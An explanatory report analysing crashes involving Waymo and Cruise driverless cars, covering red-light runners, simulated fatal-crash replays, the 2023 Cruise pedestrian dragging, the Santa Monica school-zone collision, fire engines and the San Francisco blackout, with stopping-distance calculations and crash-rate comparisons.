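At about 10:40 p.m. on November 3, 2023, a car fleeing the California Highway Patrol ran a red light at Folsom and 11th streets in San Francisco. According to Waymo's federal report, a driverless Waymo had been waiting at the light with a human-driven car in the lane to its right. Both moved off on green, and the fleeing car came from their right and hit them. It then struck two pedestrians on the sidewalk, one of whom had major injuries. ABC7 News' *Several injured after police chase ends in SF crash* (2023) reports that the Waymo was carrying passengers and that none of them were hurt. The Machine Record matches the two accounts to the same crash.

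The human driver beside the Waymo made the same move on the same green light and had the same crash. This is only one driver, but it suggests the Waymo did nothing unusual.

Waymo gives its car's speed as 18 mph. Reaching that speed from a standstill takes roughly three to four seconds at 2 to 3 m/s², so the fleeing driver ran the light well after it had changed. At 40 mph, the fleeing car would have been 50 to 70 metres away when the Waymo began to move, and further at a higher speed. The car in the next lane may have blocked part of the Waymo's view, although roof sensors can often see over an ordinary car. The report leaves out the fleeing car's speed and whether the Waymo braked.

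In the Los Angeles crash, at 10:07 p.m. on a September night in 2026, a human driver went against the direction of traffic, a more basic violation than running a light. According to the federal narrative reproduced by The Machine Record, which doesn't mention a red light, an SUV going the other way at high speed entered an intersection and crossed three lanes towards a Waymo. The Waymo began to slow, but the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

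Braking can't prevent a crash like this, because a stopped car is still in the way, but it can make the crash less severe. The narrative doesn't include either vehicle's speed, but if the SUV was going 50 mph and the Waymo 30, they were closing at 80 mph. If the Waymo had managed to stop, the closing speed would have been 50 mph and the energy about 39% as great.

Two Waymos were stopped at an intersection on Van Buren Street in Phoenix at about 11:15 a.m. on November 16, 2026, when an oncoming SUV hit one of them at speed. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* collects the accounts of four local news outlets. Waymo says the impact pushed its car into the next lane, where it hit the second Waymo. It also hit the vehicle behind.

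Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries (Wong, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, 2026; ABC15, *Three hospitalized after SUV seen colliding with multiple Waymo vehicles in Phoenix*, 2026). The SUV's driver was the most badly hurt. Police suspected speeding but had no estimate of the speed, and none of the accounts establishes that the driver ran a red light. Like a car struck from behind while stopped, the Waymo had almost no chance to get out of the way.

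Milder crashes are better evidence of what braking can do. In June 2026, a Waymo in Los Angeles had a green light when an SUV entered from the left-turn lane of the cross street. The Waymo's recorded speed was 1 mph, so it had probably almost stopped when they collided, and nobody reported an injury. That month, another Waymo in the city began to slow as it entered an intersection where a car had stopped partway in. They still collided, and the Waymo's recorded speed was 27 mph, but the report again lists only property damage.

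### Replaying fatal crashes

Since no driverless fleet is involved in many fatal crashes, Waymo has also tested its software on crashes involving human drivers. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know who would use the results, reconstructed the 91 crashes that had enough records and a road layout that still matched the one at the time of the crash. The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software in simulation.

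The researchers used "initiator" for the driver who made the first unexpected move and "responder" for the driver who had to deal with it. After they left out motorcycles, heavy vehicles and roads outside Waymo's operating limits, 72 crashes remained, with 91 roles to simulate.

| Role given to Waymo's software | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
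| Responder, all crashes | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| Responder, intersection crashes | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Responder, other driver ran a red light | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because twelve of the intersection initiators had run a red light, and software that stops at red lights avoids those crashes automatically. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) fairly credits the result to "consistent, competent driving" and obeying the rules. But the test contains only mistakes that people made, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

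The responder results are more relevant to red-light runners. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the software never had to brake or steer hard. In all three unchanged crashes, someone hit the car from behind.

All four of the less severe crashes involved a driver turning left across the Waymo's path. In the mildest, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In the worst, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%. In a similar crash on a real road in Los Angeles in January 2026, an oncoming SUV turned left in front of a Waymo that was crossing on green at 33 mph, and someone had a minor injury.

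Left-turning drivers are probably harder to avoid than red-light runners because they start close to the driverless car's path and may commit at the last moment. Red-light runners often give more warning. A driver travelling at 40 mph, 30 metres from the stop line, has to brake at 5.3 m/s² to stop in time, which is close to an emergency stop. If the driver isn't slowing by then, software that has detected the car can predict the violation.

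That depends on being able to see the car, which the simulations made easier. They included buildings and other fixed obstacles but left out most other traffic, because police records seldom describe it, so nothing like the car beside the Waymo in San Francisco could block the view. The researchers also made the test harder in some ways. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result. When a light had turned green during the approach, they treated it as green throughout, so Waymo's car arrived faster and had less time to respond.

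### Comparison with an attentive driver

Many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were drunk, and others may have been distracted, so they are easy to outperform. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues followed up in 2022 with *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, which compares the software with a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, a standard no real driver meets all the time.

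The model's reaction time is based on recordings of real drivers and depends on how quickly it becomes clear that something is wrong. The model can brake at up to 8.3 m/s², either in a straight line or while swerving left or right. The researchers kept whichever of the three gave the best result, whereas a human would have to pick one without knowing the outcome.

The comparison covers the 16 responder cases in which the software had to take urgent action:

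| | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided, of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Crashes avoided at intersections, of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The software did better mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of the model's six crashes, the model hadn't started to brake or steer before the impact. Still, the whole difference in avoided crashes comes from two cases.

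All six of the model's crashes involved someone turning left across its path, so it also avoided every crash with a red-light runner. This was partly because it took over at the speed and position that Waymo's software had already chosen. Even so, the result suggests that an attentive driver keeping to the speed limit could have avoided those 11 fatal crashes. At least on Chandler's streets, the software's main advantage against red-light runners may be its constant attention.

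Everyone who wrote these two studies worked at Waymo, and the tests used Waymo's software and simulator, so outsiders can't easily repeat them. The company has since made the attentive-driver model part of its release process. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that new software must do at least as well as the model overall in each group of scenarios, though not in every scenario. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so a pass can't be converted into a crash rate.

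A rough calculation from real-world crash rates can separate the effect of obeying the rules from the effect of responding well to drivers who break them. A crossing crash usually has one driver who broke a rule and one who had to respond, so a fleet that never broke the rules but responded no better than people do would have about 50% fewer of these crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 61% fewer T-bone and angle crashes, which isn't clearly better than 50% given the margin of error. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* reports a much larger reduction, 96% fewer intersection crashes with an injury. If that figure is right, the software must also have avoided, or made harmless, more than nine in ten of the crashes that other drivers start.

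### The cost of defensive driving on green

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish emergency manoeuvres from what they call conflict avoidance, which means driving so that an emergency is less likely. One example is slowing when a driver waiting to turn starts to inch out. Several precautions of this kind could protect a car that has a green light, but all of them have drawbacks.

A car at the front of the queue can wait a second or two after the light turns green, which helps it avoid drivers who enter just after their own light has turned red. But a car starting from rest already has some protection, because accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs 2.8 seconds to reach a crossing lane 8 metres away. A car that arrives at 25 mph just as the light turns green gets there in 0.7 seconds, so it benefits more from slowing down.

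In San Francisco, a one-second delay would have left the Waymo about 7 metres further back. The fleeing car's left side hit the fronts of the two waiting cars, so with the delay it would probably have passed ahead of them. But the same delay would have put the Waymo in the path of a driver who came through a second later. When someone runs a light several seconds into the red, a fixed delay helps only by luck, so a driverless car has to keep checking the cross street as it moves through the intersection.

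Delay also uses up green time. Cars leave a queue about 2 seconds apart, so each second the first one waits reduces that lane's flow by half a car per cycle. The driver behind may also start moving when the light changes and hit the car in front if it hasn't moved.

At a blind corner, slowing down works because it moves the last point at which the car can stop. Suppose the corner of a building is 6 metres to the side of the car's path and 5 metres back from the runner's. At 25 mph the car must decide whether to stop when it is 12 metres from the runner's path. From there it can see only about 10 metres down the cross street, which at 40 mph is 0.6 seconds of warning. At 15 mph it can stop within about 5 metres. By then it is almost level with the corner and can see more than 100 metres. (This treats the sensors as being at the front bumper, so a car that relies on roof sensors would need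 to go slower still.)

Slowing from 25 to 15 mph and speeding up again adds about 2 seconds. If a car did this ten times in a mile, it would add 20 seconds to a drive of about two and a half minutes. The car would also be braking at green lights, which drivers behind don't expect. A company could reasonably limit the slowing to corners where the view is very short or where drivers often run the light.

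Swerving has no drawback until the car needs to do it, but it is of limited use on slow streets. In the attentive-driver model, a car can accelerate sideways at up to 6.4 m/s², so it needs at least 0.8 seconds to move 2 metres to one side. At 25 mph it travels 8.8 metres in that time, about the distance it would need to brake to a stop. At 40 mph it travels 14 metres during the swerve but would need 23 metres to stop, so swerving has a clear advantage at higher speeds.

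To swerve safely, the car also needs free space to steer into. To pass behind a vehicle coming from the right, it has to steer right, and in San Francisco the other waiting car was on that side. In one of the Chandler simulations, Waymo's software avoided a head-on crash by moving to the right within its lane. The Waymo in Los Angeles was already in the right lane, so steering much further right would have taken it towards the kerb and the streetlight. The 2022 study ruled out swerves that left the road or hit a kerb, but a real car must also check for cyclists and other traffic in the fraction of a second before it steers.

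## Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. As in the red-light cases, a human driver started the crash, but the Cruise car's software almost certainly made the woman's injuries worse.

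The second-by-second record comes from a filing by Cruise (2024) that contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned both, and the public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines and criticised some of the conclusions. Philip Koopman is an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated car safety.

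### What the Cruise car detected

The Cruise car and a Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right lane. When the light turned green, both cars moved forward as the woman was about to cross on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the far crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
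| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops, blocked by oncoming traffic | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
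| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The car's lidar had detected the woman 38 seconds before the impact, and the software had correctly labelled her as a pedestrian. At 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other, so the predicted paths didn't make it slow the car.

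The driverless car's software kept losing track of the woman as she tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof, and it last identified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. The car braked because a simpler check found that something was occupying the road ahead. The braking command came half a second after she landed and slowed the car by only 0.5 mph before it hit her.

### Whether it could have stopped

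Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her if the software had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, so software that responded only after she landed there would have had to command braking instantly.

The Nissan's impact with the pedestrian gave 2.1 seconds more warning. The Cruise car still had about 23 metres to travel, and by Exponent's figures it needed less than 7 metres to stop. If it had started braking one second after the Nissan hit her, it would have stopped with about 9 metres to spare.

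Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided it either. For the human driver, it seems to have added a reaction time of 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to a braking time of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds and found that the total exceeded the 2.9 seconds available. This test is wrong because a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would have covered at a steady speed in the same time. By Exponent's own stopping calculation, a driver who braked within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact would have stopped in time. A reaction time of 2.1 seconds is at the fast end of Exponent's range for unexpected hazards at night, so most drivers would probably still have hit her, some at a lower speed.

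Koopman also objects to how the driverless car drove before the Nissan hit her. The driverless car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. He argues that this may have broken a California law requiring drivers to take due care near a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The law requires drivers to slow down "or take any other action" needed for the pedestrian's safety, so it isn't clear that the car broke it.

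But his safety argument is sound. If the car had stayed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres away when she landed, instead of 6.5. Even with the same half-second delay, it could have stopped in about 7 metres.

### Why it pulled over with her underneath

Cruise's software had a subsystem that detected collisions and selected the car's response. After some collisions, the car stayed where it was, and after others it pulled over to avoid blocking traffic or being hit again. The response depended on what the car had hit, how severe the impact seemed and which side of the car was struck.

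To work out which side of the car had been hit, the software used its last tracking data from before the impact. The woman was lying on the ground so close to the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar. The sensors could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, to which the car was programmed to respond by stopping in the outermost lane. If the software had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed still.

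The car was already in the outermost lane, so it still shouldn't have moved. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software calculated that the car needed to go further. If either the impact location or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The software drove on because it had misjudged where the person was. Losing track of the woman's identity did not affect this decision, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or another large object as a possible person.

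One of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but didn't identify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made the wheels turn at different speeds. The software misclassified this as a fault in the car and ended the pullover. Otherwise, the car might have kept going for up to 100 feet.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that complaints about stalled robotaxis blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars moving quickly. Waiting five seconds would have done little harm here. In a few places, such as a railway crossing, waiting could be more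 dangerous than moving, but a map can mark those places in advance.

### What Cruise fixed

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 driverless systems. The company changed the collision detection software after one of its cars hit a woman and then moved again. It determined that with the update, the car would have remained stationary after the collision. Cruise put the update on its supervised test cars first because it had stopped driverless operation on October 26.

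In the longer version of the filing, Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 271.3 million miles, as Waymo's has, would have between 3 and 27 such collisions. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or a death per million miles, or about one every 5 million miles. If every collision caused a serious injury, this defect alone could have led to serious-injury crashes at 5% to 48% of the human rate.

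The recall dealt only with what the car did after a collision. On October 16, 2023, NHTSA had started a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed the investigation in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise no longer operated any cars. NHTSA never published a finding on whether the cars had been driving cautiously enough.

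Cruise representatives didn't mention the dragging when they briefed state and federal regulators the next day. They relied on a video, which connection problems may have kept the regulators from seeing properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company's chief executive resigned.

### A cyclist behind a truck

The Cruise car had a clear view of the woman for most of the half-minute before the crash. On February 6, 2024, a driverless Waymo in San Francisco hit a cyclist its sensors couldn't detect until it was too late to stop.

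According to Waymo's statement at the time, its car had stopped at a four-way stop, and a large truck was coming through the intersection from the opposite direction. The Waymo moved off when its turn came. A cyclist riding close behind the truck then crossed into the Waymo's path, presumably by turning left. Waymo said that the car braked hard once the cyclist was fully visible but couldn't avoid the collision, and that the cyclist had minor scratches.

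The statement didn't include any speeds or specify whether the cyclist had stopped before entering the intersection. The cyclist would have been going out of turn by following the truck straight through. But cyclists and drivers sometimes follow the vehicle ahead through a four-way stop, so a planner should allow for someone behind a truck.

A moving truck hides a given piece of road only briefly, so the Waymo would not have to wait long for a clear view. If the back of the truck is 8 metres from drawing level with the Waymo and the truck is moving at 5 metres per second, it will pass in 1.6 seconds. The sensors will then have a view down the whole opposing lane, and the Waymo will detect a cyclist before it commits to crossing. It could also creep forward at 3 mph, since it can stop from that speed in about half a metre. Either option could cause some of the confusion that hesitant cars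 already cause at four-way stops, but a delay of under two seconds is unlikely to add much.

### Planning for people the car can't see

When parked or queuing vehicles line a street, they block a driverless car's view however long it waits. The car therefore has to choose a speed that allows for people it hasn't detected.

A planner can account for hidden pedestrians by tracking which parts of the road its sensors can and can't see. At the edge of each hidden area, such as the gap between two parked cars, it adds an imaginary person who might step out. It then calculates where that person could be half a second later, a second later and so on, and checks whether the car could stop or steer clear.

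The planner needs to estimate how likely someone is to step out from behind a parked vehicle. Without that estimate, it would have to plan for a hidden person every time, and the car would pass every parked vehicle very slowly. The estimated probability should be much higher beside a school at drop-off time than on an empty street at 3 a.m. Even a low probability can justify slowing down if the collision would be severe.

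In the example below, a child runs out at 3 metres per second from between two stopped vehicles. The car's path begins 1.5 metres from those vehicles, so the child reaches it in half a second. The software reacts in 0.3 seconds, and the car brakes at 7 m/s². The human driver reacts in 1.1 seconds, the fastest time in Exponent's range for an attentive driver who expects a hazard.

As with red-light runners, there is a danger zone in which the car is too close to stop but too far away to pass before the child arrives.

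| Speed | Distance the automated car needs to stop | Its danger zone | Its highest impact speed | Human driver's danger zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 12.3 m | 6.7 m | 22 mph | 15.6 m |
| 17 mph | 6.4 m | 2.6 m | 14 mph | 8.7 m |
| 10 mph | 2.8 m | 0.5 m | 7 mph | 4.1 m |

(The zones treat a child who has entered the path as staying in it. Some would run clear in time, while others would run into the side of a passing car.)

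Slowing from 25 to 10 mph shortens the automated car's danger zone by more than 90%. Its faster reaction also matters a great deal, since its danger zone at 17 mph is shorter than the human driver's at 10 mph. This makes a collision less likely, but the automated car at 17 mph can still hit the child at up to 14 mph, compared with at most 10 mph for the human driver at the lower speed.

Driving at 10 mph instead of 17 adds about 9 seconds to a 100-metre block. That is a small delay outside a school for half an hour each morning. But if the car drove at 10 mph past all the parked vehicles in a city, a mile that takes two and a half minutes at 25 mph would take six.

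### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, it was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child.

Early accounts, including NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), describe the girl as running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has since examined video from the car and from a school camera, and its preliminary findings differ. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round the front of it and ran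 across the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban, the next vehicle in the queue.

Children were likely to get out of a line of cars outside a school at that hour, which matters for judging how predictable the crash was. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school before it turned into the street. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) adds that other children and a crossing guard were in the area, though police said the girl crossed away from the guard and outside a crosswalk.

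The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. A car can gain 2 mph over that distance with gentle acceleration, so the Waymo's speed alone doesn't show that it broke the 15 mph limit.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car's software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimates, based on its model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car moving at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

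The comparison is plausible, within limits. If the model driver braked as hard as the Waymo, the difference in impact speed means the driver started braking only about 0.3 seconds later than the car did, which is very quick for a person. On the assumptions in the table above, the girl appeared about 6 metres ahead of the car, so a driver at 17 mph who took 1.1 seconds to react would have hit her without slowing.

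But the model assumes that the human driver is travelling at the Waymo's speed. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that the model measures only how the driver reacts once the child is visible, not whether the car should already have been going more slowly. A careful driver, he told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. He points out that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

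The published speeds support his objection. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, compared with 15² = 225 for stopping from 15 mph. If the girl had come out the same distance ahead of a Waymo doing 15 mph, and it had braked equally hard, it would have stopped before reaching her, whatever its reaction time. The margin is small, though, and Waymo's figures are rounded.

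A human driver would have had to go more slowly than that to stop in time. With the girl 6 metres ahead, a driver who reacted as quickly as Waymo's model could have stopped from about 12 mph, and one who took 1.1 seconds to react could have stopped from about 9 mph. Some parents and teachers probably drive that slowly past a school queue, but nobody has published how fast people were driving on that street.

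Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA who now teaches at George Mason University, called on Waymo to release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she disappeared behind the Suburban. If the car's cameras had picked up a door opening or a child beside the queue, that would have been a specific reason for the planner to slow the car. In its account, Waymo doesn't mention what the software had estimated about the queue, or whether it had slowed the car because of the school.

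NHTSA opened its investigation on January 28, covering an estimated 3,067 cars. It is examining whether the Waymo was cautious enough given the time and place, how the system is meant to behave near schools, whether it keeps to posted speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating the probable cause and plans to issue recommendations. Both investigations were still open in June 2026, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026).

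That month, Waymo (2026) introduced a new model of a careful and competent driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. The older model represented when a driver would react to a threat. The new one, the Reference Driver, can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict, which is the behaviour Koopman said was missing. Waymo's announcement doesn't include a result for Santa Monica. Researchers can get the model's code under a non-commercial licence, but they would need detailed data on what the car's sensors could detect to replay the crash.

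### Pedestrian and cyclist crash rates

Three collisions aren't enough to tell how often driverless cars hit people. The IIHS study and Waymo's own figures both include rates, but these seem at first to conflict, especially for cyclists.

Teoh and colleagues found one police-reportable pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers (rate ratio 0.24) but 19% more cyclist crashes (rate ratio 1.19). Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 7 pedestrian injury crashes against an expected 93 (93% fewer) and 9 cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65 (86% fewer).

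The institute's ratios are very uncertain because they are based on so few crashes. For cyclists, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's true rate could be well below the human rate or more than three times as high. The same method gives an interval of roughly 0.03 to 1.7 for pedestrians. One more pedestrian crash would have doubled the ratio to 0.48.

Chance isn't the whole explanation, however. Waymo's figures imply a ratio of 0.14 for cyclists, which lies outside the institute's interval. Working backwards from the ratios gives the rates behind them:

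| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars (Teoh and colleagues) | Waymo's cars (Waymo) | Human drivers (Teoh and colleagues) | Human drivers (Waymo's benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pedestrians | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| With cyclists | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The two sources are fairly close on how often Waymo's cars hit people, given the small counts, but their rates for human drivers differ by a factor of four or five. Comparing the institute's four crashes with Waymo's benchmark for human drivers would give 94% fewer pedestrian crashes and 75% fewer cyclist crashes, not far from the company's own results.

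Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes explains part of the gap, but a difference of about a factor of three remains. Much of that probably comes from location. Waymo's benchmark gives the most weight to neighbourhoods that tend to have many pedestrians and cyclists, while the institute's averages include suburbs that may have few cyclists. This makes the institute's human rates too low for a fair comparison, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Waymo's are too high.

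The thresholds also differ. Teoh and colleagues judged only 15% of the pedestrian crashes in their full sample to be definitely or possibly police-reportable. Waymo counts any alleged injury, so the Santa Monica crash is presumably one of the seven.

A stricter test applies the institute's crash rates for human drivers to Waymo's longer record of 271.3 million miles. At those rates, human drivers would have about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes. Waymo had 7 and 9, which is 69% and 34% fewer. The reduction for pedestrians is therefore large with either benchmark. The reduction for cyclists could be anywhere from modest to very large, and with the institute's benchmark, the difference between 9 and 14 could easily be chance.

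Cruise had described the October 2023 crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but NHTSA later counted five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency's summary doesn't give the mileage or the dates, so the two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving.

The five collisions came from 1,113 reports of a conflict between a Cruise car and a pedestrian, or about one in 220. A rate per encounter would be a better basis for comparison than a rate per mile because it wouldn't depend on how many people were out walking. Researchers would need to define a conflict the same way for every company and for human drivers, but NHTSA's summary doesn't include Cruise's definition.

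## Sirens, dark signals and school buses

Drivers with a green light must still yield to a fire engine with its siren on. When a traffic signal loses power, they must stop and take turns, and they must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights even where there is no intersection. In these situations, a driverless car's software has to detect that the ordinary right of way is suspended, apply the rule that replaces it, and choose a safe action. Driverless cars have failed at different stages of that process, and in one case a human employee made the mistake.

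### The fire engine at Turk and Polk

Shortly after 10 p.m. on August 17, 2023, a driverless Cruise car crossing on a green light collided with a fire engine at Turk and Polk streets in San Francisco. Fortune (2023) reports that the engine had its lights and siren on, and that an ambulance took the car's passenger to hospital with injuries Cruise believed weren't severe.

KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* includes the company's account from Greg Dieterich, Cruise's general manager in the city. He said the car detected the siren as soon as it stood out from background noise, and identified the fire engine almost as soon as it came into view. But buildings hid the cross street until the car was very close to the intersection. The fire engine had also moved into the oncoming lane to get past the red light, which made its path harder to predict.

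The engine was also harder to see in time because it was in the oncoming lane. Video showed it apparently heading south, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless Cruise car struck by SF firetruck, injuring passenger, company says* (2023). Andriola and colleagues quote a Cruise narrative that has no date or street but fits this crash. It describes damage to the car's passenger side, so the engine probably came from the car's right. Traffic from the right normally uses the far side of the cross street, but the oncoming lane is on the near side, where the car reaches the engine's path sooner and the corner building hides more of the engine.

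The table shows how far up the engine's lane the car can see from the last point at which it can still stop. The corner is the blind one from the red-light example, and the engine's lane is 3.5 metres beyond the oncoming lane.

| Car's speed | Engine in its own lane | Engine in the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 m | 10 m |
| 20 mph | The whole street | 15 m |
| 15 mph | The whole street | Over 100 m |

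A fire engine doing 30 mph covers 10 metres in about 0.75 seconds, while a car at 25 mph needs about 1.7 seconds to cross its path. A car that stays at 25 mph until it sees the engine may therefore be too late to avoid a collision, however good its cameras are.

A siren can warn a car before the fire engine is visible, because sound carries round corners. A fire engine 100 metres away takes 7.5 seconds to arrive at 30 mph, and a car can slow gently from 25 to 15 mph in just over 2 seconds. Sirens also echo between buildings, so a car may detect that a fire engine is near without identifying which street it is on, but slowing down helps whichever way the engine is coming from.

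Cruise later made this change. InsideEVs reported that the updated cars slowed when they detected a siren and were better at recognising different sirens, fire hoses and caution tape. Slowing for a siren changes how the car decides to act, because it no longer has to locate the fire engine first. The improved recognition suggests that detection also had room to improve, despite Dieterich's account.

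Andriola and colleagues classify the narrative as a case of an automated car not yielding when another driver expected it to. That is fair, because a fire crew expects traffic to stop for the siren. But they also attribute the whole group of crossing crashes to other drivers' violations, even though a fire engine on an emergency call may lawfully pass a red light. Counts of crashes in which "the other driver ran the light" may therefore include some in which the driverless car had to give way.

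The crash came a week after California's Public Utilities Commission approved a large expansion of robotaxi service. On the evening of the crash, a driver running a red light also hit another Cruise car. The state's DMV warned that it could suspend or revoke Cruise's permits and asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed, as KTVU's *Cruise will comply with DMV request to cut fleet in half* reports. Halving the fleet should roughly halve how often its cars encounter fire engines, but it doesn't make any individual encounter safer.

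### Dark signals in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars began to stop in traffic lanes and intersections.

Drivers must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. It is harder to handle than an ordinary all-way stop, because intersections with signals often have several lanes on each approach. Police also directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and an officer's gestures override the all-way-stop rule.

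Waymo's software already had the rule. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to go. In such cases the employee gives the car information or advice, and the software still does the driving.

When a car can't see a lit signal, there is good reason to check whether the power is out, because glare or an obstruction may have hidden a working signal from its cameras. If the signal is red and the car treats it as dark, the car will stop and then pull out in front of cross traffic that has a green.

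Suppose the cameras miss a working signal once in 10,000 approaches, and a signal is dark just as rarely. If the cameras detect no light, the chance that the signal is really dark is only about 50%. In a blackout that has put out 90% of the area's signals, the odds that it is dark are about 90,000 to 1, and the check is pointless. But the software can use those odds only if it has information about the blackout. Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional outages.

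### Why the requests piled up

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. At a city hearing in March 2026, its director of product for driving behaviour, Chinmay Jain, said the cars had coped with the early stages of the blackout. By evening they were making more requests than the remote staff could answer promptly, and some cars waited in intersections for a reply. The Voice of San Francisco, which covered the hearing, reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

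A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. They can keep up with 18 a minute. But if 26 a minute arrive for 20 minutes, 120 cars end up waiting, and the newest request will wait 6 minutes for an answer. When arrivals fall back to 18 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 2 cars a minute, so it takes another hour to clear.

Seventy assistants could have handled the average rate of crossings at dark signals. Waymo said that just over 800 of its cars entered the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. If all 7,000 crossings took place in those 11 hours, the cars made about 11 a minute. If every crossing had generated a request that took two minutes to answer, about 21 assistants would have been busy on average.

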